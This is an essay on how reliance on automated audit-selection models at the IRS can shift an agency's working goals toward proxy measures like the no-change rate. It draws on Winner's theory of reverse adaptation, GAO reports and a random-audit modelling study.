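# How deploying capable AI shifts the goals of the institutions meant to oversee it

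## Institutions, their principals and their goals

Governments use automated systems to choose tax returns for audit, find overpaid benefits and decide claims. Laws and official policies set out the purposes of this work, and agencies, auditors, courts and parliaments are responsible for keeping the systems to those purposes. But an institution that relies on a system may come to pursue whatever the system does easily instead of its original purpose. The political theorist Langdon Winner called this pattern reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means. The question belongs to organisational sociology as much as to AI governance, because officials treated procedures as ends in themselves long before they had computers.

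For example, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, states in its *Servicewide Policy Statements* (2026) that its "primary objective" in choosing returns for audit is to promote the highest degree of voluntary compliance, which means people filing and paying correctly of their own accord. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how the IRS picks returns that claim refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. It identifies the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed, as the primary measure of how well the selection software performs. A low rate suggests that examiners mostly audited people whose returns were wrong, but it doesn't show whether anyone else filed more honestly as a result.

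That gap proves little by itself. Under the same IRS policy, staff are to use statistics on the probability of substantial error and to make efficient use of examiners' time, and a count of fruitless audits is relevant to both. To tell whether the IRS has changed its goal or only chosen a rough measure of the same goal, one needs to know who set the goal and where to look for a change in it.

### From citizens to software

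A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an institution acts. In a democracy the principals form a chain. Citizens elect a legislature, the legislature passes a tax law and funds an agency to administer it, and the agency's leaders write policies and assign the work to divisions. At the IRS, the Wage and Investment Division has handled the credit returns. According to GAO, the division first decides how many audits to do. Software then flags doubtful returns and scores them, and the division works down from the highest score until it reaches that number.

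Instructions get narrower at each step of delegation. Congress wants a tax system that people comply with, while the scoring model that the IRS used until 2024 had to predict, from past audit records, whether a new audit would end in "change" or "no change". That task leaves out much of the original purpose, so someone further up the chain has to keep that purpose in mind.

Citizens have a harder time monitoring an institution than principals closer to it do. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 active uses of AI as of June 2025. The public inventory left out about half of them, because 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or research projects exempt from reporting.

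An overseer is an institution answerable for an automated system. It can be the agency that runs the system, as the IRS runs its selection software, or a body that checks the agency. That body may be an auditor such as GAO, an ombudsman, a court, or a parliament. A legislature can be both a principal, when it writes the law, and an overseer, when its committees question the agency about what it did.

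This kind of checking is a form of accountability. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. GAO can clearly question and judge the IRS, but consequences are less certain because GAO only recommends changes and the IRS decides whether to make them. The IRS agreed to all six recommendations that GAO made in 2024 about credit audits, including one to use more performance measures. Across its work as a whole, though, the IRS has been slow to carry out GAO's recommendations. It had 26 priority recommendations open in September 2025 and had carried out one of them by the following June, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). Most of the power to change a system therefore stays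 with the overseer that runs it and has the most invested in it.

Oversight bodies have their own goals, and these can shift too. An auditor who receives only the figures that an agency's software produces may come to ask only about those figures. GAO noticed this danger at the IRS in 1999, when its *Tax Administration* warned that the no-change rate, the extra tax that examiners recommended and the share of it that the IRS collected gave an incomplete picture of how well audits worked. Data on how audits affect voluntary compliance, the policy's stated objective, were "not readily available".

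### Stated goals, working goals and proxy measures

An institution's stated goal is the purpose written in its law, mandate or policy. Its working goal is the purpose that its effort, money and rewards actually serve. The term "working goal" is shorthand for a pattern in what the institution's people spend their time on and get credit for, since an institution has no mind of its own.

The distinction is an old one in sociology. Charles Perrow, in the reference work *Organizations*, by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, separated the goals in official statements from "operative" goals, which show in the policies an organisation actually carries out. His example was a general hospital in which control passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators. Its official statements changed only gradually and did not show most of the change in its operative goals. The hospital moved from serving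 poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, put more into research relative to teaching, and began to compete with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided doing.

Stated goals tend to be vague because vague goals are easier to accept. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, observed that official goals can usually "be relied on to offend absolutely no one", while operative goals win less acceptance because they specify where the money will come from and which other aims will be neglected. In December 2015, for example, GAO reported that the IRS's small-business division had fairness in its mission statement, but the IRS had not defined the word, and participants in GAO's focus groups explained it differently. GAO also found in a companion review that the Wage and Investment Division had no established objectives for audit selection,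 though it had performance measures for audit results. Without written objectives, such measures can easily become the objectives in practice.

Such a number is a proxy measure, a quantity that people track because it is easier to observe than the goal it stands for. Every large organisation needs some. Voluntary compliance is especially hard to observe, because one would have to know how people who were never audited would have filed if there had been fewer audits or different ones. Audits that end in no change are easier to track because each one is recorded in a database.

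Kerr describes how a proxy measure went wrong in an insurance company's claims department. Managers wanted surgical claims paid accurately, and they measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers mostly kept quiet, so the measure mainly detected underpayment. Writing to a doctor for clarification took time and hurt a second measure, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New staff soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", and the department drifted towards overpayment. Kerr concluded that simple, quantifiable standards may succeed in highly predictable work but are likely to distort goals elsewhere.

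Since a working goal rarely appears in writing, one has to infer it, and there are five places to look.

Budgets come closest to a written record of an institution's goals. IRS policy describes the financial plan as the work to be done and the staff and money to be devoted to it, and says Congress may regard approved estimates as "assurances to be fulfilled". If conditions call for a material departure, the Commissioner must specify any approved variation in writing. An outsider can compare what the legislature thought it was paying for with what the agency did.

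Audit targets are more revealing. Staff in the Wage and Investment Division plan their audits with a tool that has four adjustable objectives: revenue, the no-change rate, audit time and the taxpayer response rate. Voluntary compliance is not among them. Officials told GAO that in recent years they had planned audits to maximise revenue. The software was judged by the no-change rate instead, so it would be too simple to say that this rate had become the agency's goal. Both measures cover only audited returns, however, and that emphasis has lasted. FedScoop, a technology news site, reported in its account of GAO's 2026 review that IRS officials described the value of good AI models as collecting more revenue and having fewer audits that end without a tax change.

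An agency's caseloads and staffing show what it prioritizes when it cannot do everything. For the 2023 fiscal year, 78.1 per cent of the IRS's planned audits of refundable-credit returns concerned the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for workers on low incomes. Officials told GAO that the agency audits these claims at a high rate because the returns have high rates of improper payment and because the audits are narrow and quick, so it can do more of them. One official also said that the IRS might shelve a model trained to flag returns because no staff would remain to do the audits.

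Finally, a shift in goals can appear in the wording of rules, though it is easy to read too much into wording. After GAO's criticism in 2015, the IRS wrote a definition of fairness that includes selecting returns by how likely they are to contain reporting errors. Officials have since cited a low no-change rate as a sign that selection is fair. But GAO had asked for a definition, and the IRS's version also covers respect for taxpayers' rights, so this is weak evidence that the IRS rewrote a stated goal to match a measure.

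### Goal drift and goal revision

Goal drift is a change in the working goal that no principal decided on, whereas goal revision is a change of goal that a principal made knowingly and can reverse. Only drift is a failure of oversight, but the two can look identical in an agency's caseload.

A new tool can give a legislature good reason to change an agency's goals. Suppose an agency could once find overpaid benefits only by checking files years later, so the law required it to recover the money. If matching databases lets the agency check claims before paying them, the legislature may sensibly ask it to prevent overpayments instead. The tool has led to a new goal without anyone losing control, so a theory of how goals shift should not count every such change as a loss.

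A change counts as revision only if the principal chooses it knowingly and can reverse it. A budget vote does not qualify if the change went unnoticed in an annex. Nor does a choice that the principal can no longer undo, perhaps because the agency has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand. A change that began as revision can therefore move towards drift without any further decision, as the principal loses the means to reverse it.

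Much of the hard evidence falls between the two. Congress strengthened agencies' duty to report improper payments in the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, and IRS officials told GAO that the agency must submit a yearly plan with targets for reducing them. Audits of Earned Income Tax Credit returns have been part of that plan. Some of the attention to those returns therefore comes from a principal, Congress, although a duty to reduce improper payments is much less specific than an instruction to judge software by its no-change rate.

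A legislature's silence is harder to interpret than a statute. Perrow noted that a legislature may be content for a welfare organisation merely to exist, as a sign that someone is making an effort, and may take no interest unless serious complaints arrive. The organisation is then free to pursue other goals. On that account, silence allows goals to drift, and it would be a mistake to treat it as consent. Kerr adds that those who set the rewards may be getting the behaviour they wanted while claiming to want something else, which he classes as hypocrisy. A legislature that praises fairness but funds only recoveries may have changed its goal without admitting it.

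### A test for reverse adaptation

To show that an automated system has shifted an institution's goal, one needs evidence for four claims:

1. The working goal changed.
2. The change follows what the system does cheaply.
3. No principal decided on it.
4. With a different tool, it would not have happened.

A case that meets the first claim but not the third is goal revision. A case that meets the first three but not the last is still goal drift, though something other than AI deployment caused it, perhaps a budget cut or a new minister.

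It is hard to show that a goal changed, because a change of goal at one level of description is a change of means at another. When the US National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis took up diseases other than polio, some observers saw a new goal. Perrow pointed out that if its goal had been research on disease, or keeping the organisation alive, then only the means had changed. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing the level of description beforehand, using the wording of the law or policy in force when the system arrived, and finding out what the institution was doing at that date. The IRS case is weak on this point. If the division had no established objectives for audit selection in 2015, there is no clear earlier goal to compare with later ones.

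It is easier to see how the change in goals is linked to what AI makes easy. The IRS has many past audits labelled "change" or "no change", and it can train a model on them with little extra work. There is no comparable record of taxpayers who became more careful because a neighbour was audited. Finding out whether a principal decided on the change in goals means searching statutes, budgets and hearings, which can at least be completed.

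The claim about a different tool is the hardest to establish because nobody can run the same agency both with and without the software. Kerr's example of the insurance department involves no automated system, only a badly chosen count and a deadline, yet the department's purpose still shifted. Proxy measures also tend to predate the tools that people blame for them. GAO was already analysing no-change rates in 1999, two years before the IRS introduced its present selection system for credit returns, though an older scoring method was in use by then.

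Officials in the Wage and Investment Division told GAO that changing the objectives in their planning tool tends to make little difference. They said that, with the same resources, a plan designed only to protect revenue resembles one designed to optimise the time that audits take. If quite different aims lead to much the same audits, an observer cannot infer the aim from the audits. The number of examiners may also shape the workload more than any software does, and a different tool with the same staff might have led to a similar result.

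The best evidence would come from agencies with the same mandate and budget but different tools, or from one agency that changed only its tool. The IRS came close to the second case when it replaced its scoring model in 2024. In the pilot, the new model selected largely different returns from the old one, so the choice of tool affects who faces an audit. But the IRS also changed its measure of success in that pilot by counting revenue, so the results cannot show which change would have shifted the agency's working goal.

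## Reverse adaptation: Winner's theory of ends adjusted to means

The claim that software can shift an agency's goal conflicts with the usual view of tools. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) described that view as a linear sequence in which someone starts with an end in mind, chooses among the available instruments, uses the chosen one in the established way, and judges the result by the original end. He thought this sequence was the exception in practice, though people still hold it up as the ideal.

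Winner argued that it fails in large systems because hardly anyone follows the line from start to finish. Consumers enjoy a finished product whose purpose and design they had no part in choosing, which he called "utilization" to distinguish it from use. Other people work in the middle, at the stage he called instrumentality, keeping the parts of the system running together. Audit selection at the IRS works in much the same way. Congress states a purpose, a division works down a list of scores, and the taxpayer sees only the audit, so nobody takes all four steps.

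Winner found important cases of reverse adaptation at this middle stage. He defined it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In his view, people still want, think and decide at every step, and every technology starts out with a purpose, so machines had not broken free of human wishes. He compared the situation to a car that has a driver at the wheel but doesn't always respond as ordinary talk about tools would suggest.

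### How ends change

Reverse adaptation starts with standards that make sense for machinery, such as an assembly line's speed, precise measurement and efficiency (the most output for a given input). Winner argued that people then apply these standards to learning, leisure and conversation, where they would once have seemed out of place. His example was the fashion for speed reading, which is judged by words per minute and comprehension. Nietzsche advised readers to go for a walk and ponder what they had read, but by that standard the time spent walking is wasted.

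One explanation Winner gave for this spread is psychological. Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people, thought modern society demanded so much problem-solving, measurement and self-control that these habits came to dominate the rest of the personality. The other explanation, which applies more directly to government, is about how organisations set up their decisions. Questions about how to do something crowd out questions about why, until nobody can separate the two. An official may care a great deal about fairness and still spend the afternoon in a meeting held only to choose between two scoring models.

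The French sociologist Ellul (1964), in *The Technological Society*, had already argued that people lose sight of ends as means multiply. They assume they know what the ends are, put their effort into finding the best technique, and stop discussing the ends. In a passage that Winner quotes, Ellul adds that people still talk about justice and liberty but have no idea what conditions these would require.

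People then redefine their general ends to suit the available technique. The wish to move about becomes a wish to own a car, and the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service. Anyone who depends on the telephone also depends on the exchanges, the lines and the company that maintains them, so the need to communicate turns into support for the whole network. Winner remarked that whenever he switched on his electric typewriter, he voted for everything operated by Consolidated Edison, the New York electricity company. Similarly, a tax agency's duty to promote honest filing could become a need for a scoring model, and then for past audits labelled "change" or "no change" to train it on.

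Measurement techniques take the process further. Each measures some things and leaves out others, and people have to adapt to it if they want to be counted. Winner's example was the computer-scored test in American schools, which could measure only what a student could show by pencilling in squares during a four-hour examination. Some high-school seniors spent most of their time practising for it. Some people worried that basic writing skills were getting worse because multiple-choice tests didn't measure them, and an official of the testing organisation passed on teachers' warning that schools would not value writing unless the College Board tested it.

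This is thin evidence, since one official's remark and a general worry don't show that students wrote worse or that the tests were the cause. But the example illustrates how a cheap operation can alter an institution's purpose. A scanner could read pencil marks cheaply but couldn't read essays, so a school whose reputation depended on the scores had a reason to teach what pencil marks could show. The "no change" label at the IRS plays much the same role as the pencil mark.

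### Five patterns in large organisations

Winner then applied the idea to whole organisations. A large system such as a power grid has many interdependent parts, and trouble in anything its managers don't control can disrupt the rest, so they plan and try to extend their control. The system's goals are also outside their control, because customers, voters and legislators can change their minds. The original goal may also limit the system's growth. Managers therefore have a reason to secure goals that suit the existing system, just as they secure its supplies.

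Whether reverse adaptation is rational depends on what rationality means. Winner thought it flagrantly violated rationality in the sense of fitting means to ends, but it is completely rational if the word means arranging technical parts in a logical and effective order.

Winner often wrote as if the system itself sought and decided things. By "system" he meant a large body of equipment together with the people in it, and he attributed the behaviour to the whole. That shorthand leaves out who acts and why, though in his own examples it is usually easy to find people whose jobs, budgets or contracts depend on the system continuing.

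Winner described five patterns of reverse adaptation: a system controls markets, influences the politics that should regulate it, seeks a mission to match its capabilities, shapes the needs it serves, or finds a crisis. The patterns involving politics, mission and crisis apply readily to public agencies, and he drew examples of each from government. The ones involving markets and needs fit agencies less well.

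The search for a new mission is the easiest to recognise. After the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) had landed astronauts on the Moon, it proposed a space shuttle, a new type of aircraft, expeditions to other planets and colonies in space. According to Winner, the underlying argument was always that the country should not let a great organisation of people, technique and equipment break up. He hypothesised that if society considers the organisation important, and the organisation needs the new purpose to survive, the purpose will win support whatever its value to society. An agency that has built a large data-matching operation and worked through its backlog would face the same temptation. But Congress had to fund NASA's new projects, and if it did so knowingly, that was goal revision rather than drift. Winner's account explains where the proposals came from better than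 it shows that anyone lost control.

Influence over politics is harder for a legislature to notice. Winner cited the railways, the oil companies and the public utilities, which had come to dominate the commissions that regulated them. But he thought the best examples were public agencies "able to write their own tickets", such as the Army Corps of Engineers, the military body that builds dams and waterways. He did not describe how the Corps did this. An agency that runs an automated system would probably gain such influence through its expertise. It often knows better than anyone else which rules it can apply cheaply, so legislators will turn to it for advice on what the rules should be.

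Winner argued that a crisis, in the form of either a threat or a shortage, can justify expansion when support for it has faded. He accused the Department of Defense of keeping several threats in preparation, so that intelligence about a "gap" was ready whenever Congress lost interest in new weapons. His example of a shortage was the energy crisis that power companies warned of while they spent millions advertising appliances that used more electricity. An organisation can do this without lying if it holds nearly all the information about its own field, because it can publish that information selectively. Outsiders who accept that there is a shortage may then be unable to ask what caused it or what else might be done. A benefits agency that alone holds the data on fraud in its caseload is in that position, which is a good reason to give an auditor access to the raw records.

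Winner's pattern of market control applies mainly to firms. Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Winner explained that a company can buy its suppliers, grow large enough to dictate prices, or fix prices and quantities years ahead by contract. A tax office has no rivals to absorb, and it already has the security those firms want. Merton (1957) pointed out in *Social Theory and Social Structure* that dissatisfied customers can take their business elsewhere, but clients of a public agency usually can't. The market pattern does matter for companies that sell systems to government, because Winner considered state contracts the most stable and desirable of all.

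The manipulation of needs fits agencies least well. No campaign will make people want an audit the way advertising can make them want an automatic garage door. The nearest equivalent in government is a minister who sees what a new system can do in a demonstration and then decides that the public needs it.

### The limits Winner set

Winner hypothesized that as large systems take over more areas of social life, reverse adaptation will become more important in settling what gets done and how. He did not present the patterns as universal, writing that people sometimes do choose a means to suit a prior end and that the two processes sometimes mix.

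Winner also denied that reverse adaptation is inherently wrong. His complaint was that most people expect ends to be set first and means chosen to serve them, and their experience no longer matches that expectation. An auditor who shares this expectation will ask whether a system met its objective, but will not think to ask whether the objective changed after the system arrived.

Winner did not test the theory. He suggested that someone might work out how much of the federal budget, or of consumer spending, reflects reverse adaptation and how much reflects the conventional model, but said such tests were not his present purpose. His cases are therefore illustrations that he picked because they fit. He would not have noticed an organisation that finished its work and retired its equipment, and without a count of such organisations we can't say how common his patterns are.

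The argument about planning and control concerns very large networks with many interdependent parts, such as electricity or aerospace. A scoring model in one division of a tax agency is much smaller. The argument about measurement doesn't depend on size, since a single examination was enough to cause reverse adaptation. It is therefore the more useful part of the theory when an agency adopts a particular piece of software.

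### How the theory differs from Ellul, Merton and Goodhart

Winner took much of his material from Ellul but disagreed with him about the conclusions to draw from it. Ellul thought it vain to pretend that anyone could check or guide the technical world. He described technicians who hoped to recover its lost ends by determining human needs numerically. They would have to leave anything that did not lend itself to mathematics to "the sphere of dreams".

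Winner quotes Ellul's prediction that separate electrical networks will have to join up, because independence is costly and technically awkward, and he reports Ellul's view that only the state can coordinate the large systems that result. Winner expected the managers of large systems to resist state coordination and to have the power to do so. The power companies he described looked to the public for investment and political support without giving the state control in return. Ellul thought that ends were fading away, but Winner thought that specific new ones were replacing them, such as more generating capacity, which benefited identifiable organisations. He inferred that the large systems direct the state. A legislature that accepted this view would watch its separate agencies more closely than any central plan.

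Merton, who wrote the introduction to the American edition of Ellul's book, had described a related process that he called displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton traced it to the discipline that a bureaucracy needs:

1. To work reliably, the organisation instils strict devotion to its rules.
2. Officials come to treat the rules as absolute and lose sight of the purposes behind them.
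3. They then adapt badly to circumstances that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. The same qualities that make the organisation efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot, ran into this when he applied for American citizenship. The law required five years' continuous residence, and Balchen had been away in Antarctica with Admiral Byrd's American expedition, on a ship that flew the American flag. The naturalisation bureau decided it could not treat the expedition's base, Little America, as American soil, so he did not qualify.

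Balchen's trouble came from officials holding on to an unchanged rule, and no new technique was involved. With the computer-scored tests, the content of education changed to suit the scanner. Even a teacher with no attachment to rules would have had the same reason to drop essay writing, so a less rule-bound staff might have helped Balchen but would have done little for the pupils. The two processes also look different from outside, since Merton's officials resist new routines while Winner's NASA went looking for new things to do. An overseer who expects only rigidity could wrongly take an agency's enthusiasm for new projects as a sign of health.

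Goodhart's law is about measures. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, the economist Charles Goodhart put it forward at a 1975 conference called by the Reserve Bank of Australia, in what he later described as a throwaway remark about monetary targets. He suggested that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. Suppose a central bank notices that inflation has followed the growth of a certain kind of money, and sets a target for that growth. Banks and their customers may shift to other kinds of money, and the old relationship then no longer holds. The central bank still wants low inflation, but it no longer has a reliable measure to guide it.

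Reverse adaptation can occur even when a measure stays accurate. The College Board's tests might have kept measuring vocabulary and arithmetic well while schools gave up on writing. Similarly, the no-change rate could accurately track fruitless audits for decades while a tax agency lost interest in voluntary compliance. Statistical checks on whether a proxy still tracks what it used to would detect Goodhart's problem but not reverse adaptation. Detecting reverse adaptation requires comparing the measure with the stated goal to see what else the goal included.

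The two can also happen together, and they probably did in Kerr's insurance department. Complaints became a poor guide to accuracy once staff learned to avoid them by overpaying, and paying out became the department's informal purpose.

### Do needs ever exist apart from the means?

Winner himself raised the objection that human needs have always depended on what was available and what other people wanted. Nobody needed a refrigerator before refrigerators existed, so it seems odd to complain that ends now follow means.

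Winner accepted the premise as "undoubtedly correct" but replied that planned manipulation of needs had become much greater than in any earlier period. He also refused to call the resulting needs false, since the people who have them feel them as strongly as any others. These needs lack autonomy, however, because they arose largely from an organisation's need for customers.

The reply turns a difference in kind into one of degree, which he did not measure. It also relies on advertising, which plays little part in tax audits or debt recovery. A better answer is available for public agencies because their goals are written down, while a consumer's wish for a car has no official text to compare it with. If an agency's goal was written before the system arrived, one can ask whether the agency still works towards it. The comparison is harder when the wording is vague, but it still has meaning.

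Some philosophers would go further than the objection. *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, an essay on the philosophy of technology, describes what it calls substantive theories, which hold that tools shape modern life so thoroughly that means and ends "cannot be separated". If that were true of every institution, reverse adaptation could never occur, because there would be no separate end to adjust. Winner's views are close to these theories, but his definition requires a distinction between means and ends, so it applies only where people had a purpose they could state before the technique arrived.

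A legislature's own wishes are a harder case, since its members may learn what to want from the agency that runs the system. Winner's idea of autonomy is useful here if one takes it to be about information. Legislators who choose the goal the system serves well after seeing an independent account of the alternatives have revised the goal. If they heard only the agency's sales pitch, it is much less clear that they chose knowingly.

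### Does the theory turn choices into fate?

The other objection is that Winner blames equipment for what people decided. A Marxist, for example, would say that the supposed demands of technology are the demands of the ruling class, which has the power to make its interests look like necessity.

In 1977 Winner offered his theory as a supplement to accounts based on class or on competing interest groups, and said that it was meant only to fill gaps in them. But a few lines later he wrote that whoever is in control, whatever their class or interests, will have to take roughly the same steps to maintain and extend large technical systems. He thought the pressures in that direction were very strong, "perhaps even insurmountable". If they were insurmountable, the other theories would have little left to explain.

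Winner drew his evidence for the bolder answer from the Russian Revolution. In 1918 Lenin urged the new Soviet government to study and adopt the Taylor system, a method of analysing workers' movements to eliminate wasted effort, even though he called it a refined form of capitalist brutality. Two years later he told young communists that they could not build a communist society until the whole country had electricity. Winner inferred that the aims of any industrial state, such as growth and military strength, had pushed back the original aims of abolishing classes and putting workers in control. But he granted that a young socialist state would have to defend itself and rescue its economy first. Enemies and poverty might have forced the same choices on Lenin whatever the character of the technology, so the case doesn't establish that it makes no difference who governs.

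Winner took the more modest position in his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (in Baker, Brooks and colleagues, *Modern Technology*, an issue of *Daedalus*, 1980). He rejected "naive technological determinism", the belief that technology develops by its own logic and then moulds society to fit. He called his approach a necessary complement to social explanations, not a replacement for them.

Two of the essay's examples show what each kind of explanation can do. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and he abandoned them after three years. By then they had served their purpose, which was to destroy the skilled workers' union. A social explanation accounts for all of this. McCormick had an end in mind and picked a tool to achieve it, so the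 case is a fairly good example of the straight line.

Researchers at the University of California developed the mechanical tomato harvester from the late 1940s onwards. Because it handled fruit roughly, they also bred hardier, less tasty tomatoes, a clear case of people adjusting an end to a means. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use one. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had gone. Winner knew of nobody who had claimed that this was a plot. He also saw the influence of large farming businesses on university research, so social factors are still part of the explanation, but explaining why the tomatoes became tougher also requires knowing how the machine picked them.

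The 1980 essay also answers the charge of fatalism better than the book's discussion of class does. Winner argued that people have the most choice when they first introduce a system, and that their options narrow as equipment, investment and habit build up around that decision. He compared introducing a technology to passing a law, because each sets a framework that may last for generations. This gives people control at the start and explains why they may feel powerless later. It also means that a principal who wants to preserve a goal has the most influence before the agency buys anything.

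In later life Winner recommended experiments that assume people can change how they depend on technology. In *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), the philosopher Nordmann quotes an interview in which Winner proposed that people disconnect from an important technical system for a week or a month and see "what problems and possibilities come into view". He had given his students the same exercise with a device they used every day. A government could try something similar by having one office select cases without its scoring model for a month. A month would be too short to undo years of investment and training, and the staff would bring their old habits with them, but they might still learn which parts of their work served the law and which served the model.

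## Choosing tax returns for audit: how a measure replaces a purpose

The IRS can audit only a small share of the returns it receives. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports about 780,000 audits among 148 million individual returns for the 2014 tax year, or roughly one in 190. To choose which returns to audit, the agency needs a quantity that a computer can estimate for every return. The chance of an error and the amount of missing tax meet that requirement, but voluntary compliance does not. Choosing returns by the chance of an error can lead to audits of very different people than choosing them by the amount of missing tax.

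### How the IRS selects returns

The oldest scoring method still in use is the Discriminant Index Function, or DIF, which the IRS introduced in 1969. DIF scores each return for its audit potential, and the IRS takes returns in descending order of score, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). A person, or now sometimes a second model, then selects the items on the return that need attention. About 29 per cent of the field audits that the small-business division closed in 2023 started with a DIF score, and the rest came through other programmes.

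A separate system, the Dependent Database, flags and scores most refundable-credit returns. It compares each claim with child-custody records and with Social Security records that link newborns to their parents. According to GAO, it selected about four-fifths of the Wage and Investment Division's audits in fiscal year 2022.

That division does all its audits by mail. The IRS asks for proof of one or a few points, such as where a child lived, and the taxpayer sends back documents. In a field audit, an examiner meets the taxpayer and may go through a business's books. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the examiner's time cost $23.09 for an ordinary return claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit and $369.70 for one that also reported substantial business income.

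Mail audits are cheap partly because the IRS can close one without hearing from the taxpayer. If the taxpayer doesn't reply by the deadline, the agency generally disallows the claim and records the case as a change. GAO reported that 25 to 36 per cent of the Dependent Database audits between 2017 and 2022 ended because the taxpayer did not respond. An unanswered audit can therefore lower the no-change rate as much as a proven false claim, even if the letter went to an old address.

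This also matters for later audits, because the division uses past results to plan them. GAO warned that the division could come to favour returns from people who tend not to reply, and IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply than others. IRS officials answered that earlier research did not suggest that many of the taxpayers who didn't reply were eligible for the credit, though they acknowledged that some probably were. GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without these cases, which would at least show how much a good rate depends on unanswered letters.

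The no-change rate still has advantages. An audit of a correct return wastes an examiner's time and worries someone who did nothing wrong. If the audit starts before the refund goes out, that person may wait months for money they need for rent. Recovered tax is also a less steady measure, since one large case can raise the average and taxpayers may win on appeal.

### A worked example

Suppose the IRS has to choose which of two tax returns to audit. Return A has a 95 per cent chance of understating the tax owed by $500, and auditing it would cost $50. Return B has a 40 per cent chance of understating the tax owed by $20,000, and auditing it would cost $1,500.

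| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that tax is missing | 95% | 40% |
| Amount missing, if any | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected missing tax (chance × amount) | $475 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $50 | $1,500 |
| Expected tax per dollar of audit cost | $9.50 | $5.33 |

A classification model, which predicts whether tax is missing, ranks A first because the chance of missing tax is 95 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. A regression model, which predicts how much tax is missing, ranks B first because the expected amount is $8,000 for B and $475 for A. If a manager then divides the expected amount by the cost of the audit, A comes first again.

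Which ranking brings in more money depends on whether the IRS is limited by the number of audits it can do or by its budget. If it has room for one more audit, B is worth far more. If it has $1,500 to spend and plenty of returns like A, it can send thirty letters and expect $14,250, compared with $8,000 from a single audit of B. Ranking by return per dollar is therefore sensible for an agency with a tight budget. But this result depends on an audit of A costing only $50, which is partly because the IRS chose to examine such returns by mail and to treat a failure to reply as an error. If the audit of A cost $90, B would bring in more per dollar.

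All of these rankings leave out the effect on other taxpayers. If an audit of B led ten other business owners in the same trade to pay $1,000 more each, while an audit of A had no such effect, B would be worth $18,000, or $12 per dollar of cost, and would beat A on that measure as well. But nobody has a real figure for this gain in voluntary compliance.

### A trial on random audits

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) tested these choices on real tax records in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*. Vertical equity means treating people differently when their circumstances, in this case their incomes, differ.

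For this test, the researchers used about 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014 in the National Research Program, for which the IRS picks returns at random within groups and checks them almost line by line. Ordinary audit records would have been a poor basis because they cover only returns that the IRS already suspected. The researchers built their models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked the test returns, and they treated the top 0.644 per cent as selected for audit. That was the average real audit rate in those years, equivalent to about 1.1 million audits a year. The researchers then added up the missing tax that the random audits had found on the selected returns.

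The simplest model, which approximates the IRS's traditional method, used linear discriminant analysis to combine the items on a return into a weighted score. The researchers compared it with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. One forest predicted whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and another predicted the amount. For comparison, the researchers also ranked the returns by the true amount of understated tax, which no agency could know in advance.

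| How returns were ranked | Missing tax found | No-change rate | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest classifier | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest regression | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| True amounts | $29.40bn | 0% | $0.33bn |

An official who looked only at the no-change rate would choose the random forest classifier. It selected far fewer returns whose audits led to no change than the simple classifier did, but it found half as much missing tax, and less than a third as much as the regression forest.

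The random forest classifier also moved audits down the income scale, choosing mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes and almost nobody in the highest-earning fifth. Yet in the random audits, the share of people who understated their tax rose fairly steadily with income, and the average amount was greatest in the top tenth. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on high earners' returns are harder to predict. If so, a model that picks the returns most likely to contain errors will favour simpler ones, even if the sums are small. The regression forest shifted audits towards high earners and came closest to the ranking by true amounts.

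The $200 threshold also mattered. When the researchers set the classifier to look for understatements of more than $10,000, it selected high earners almost exclusively and found about $10bn, but the no-change rate rose to 64 per cent. A $5,000 threshold increased the concentration on lower incomes. So a classifier doesn't have to favour small errors, but raising the threshold does not reliably fix the problem.

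Black and colleagues also tried standard methods from research on algorithmic fairness, which constrain the model, for example by requiring that people who misreport face the same chance of audit at every income level. Constraining a model that predicted the wrong thing worked much less well than changing what it predicted. The constraints did little for fairness once the model could select only a tiny share of returns, and the most expensive one cut the tax found to $0.53bn.

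### What happens when money is short

The regression forest's audits would have cost about $500m a year, but the researchers estimate that the IRS spent an average of only $125m on examiners' time for audits in those years. The researchers therefore reran the models, capping the cost at that amount instead of fixing the number of audits.

Every model, including the regression forest, chose low-income taxpayers almost exclusively when it ranked returns by predicted gain per dollar of cost. Audits in the top income tenth could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, and even large expected recoveries did not make up for the difference. When the ranking ignored cost, the regression forest used up the $125m budget on a few expensive audits that found $2.2bn, while the random forest classifier's choices found $3.7bn with the same money.

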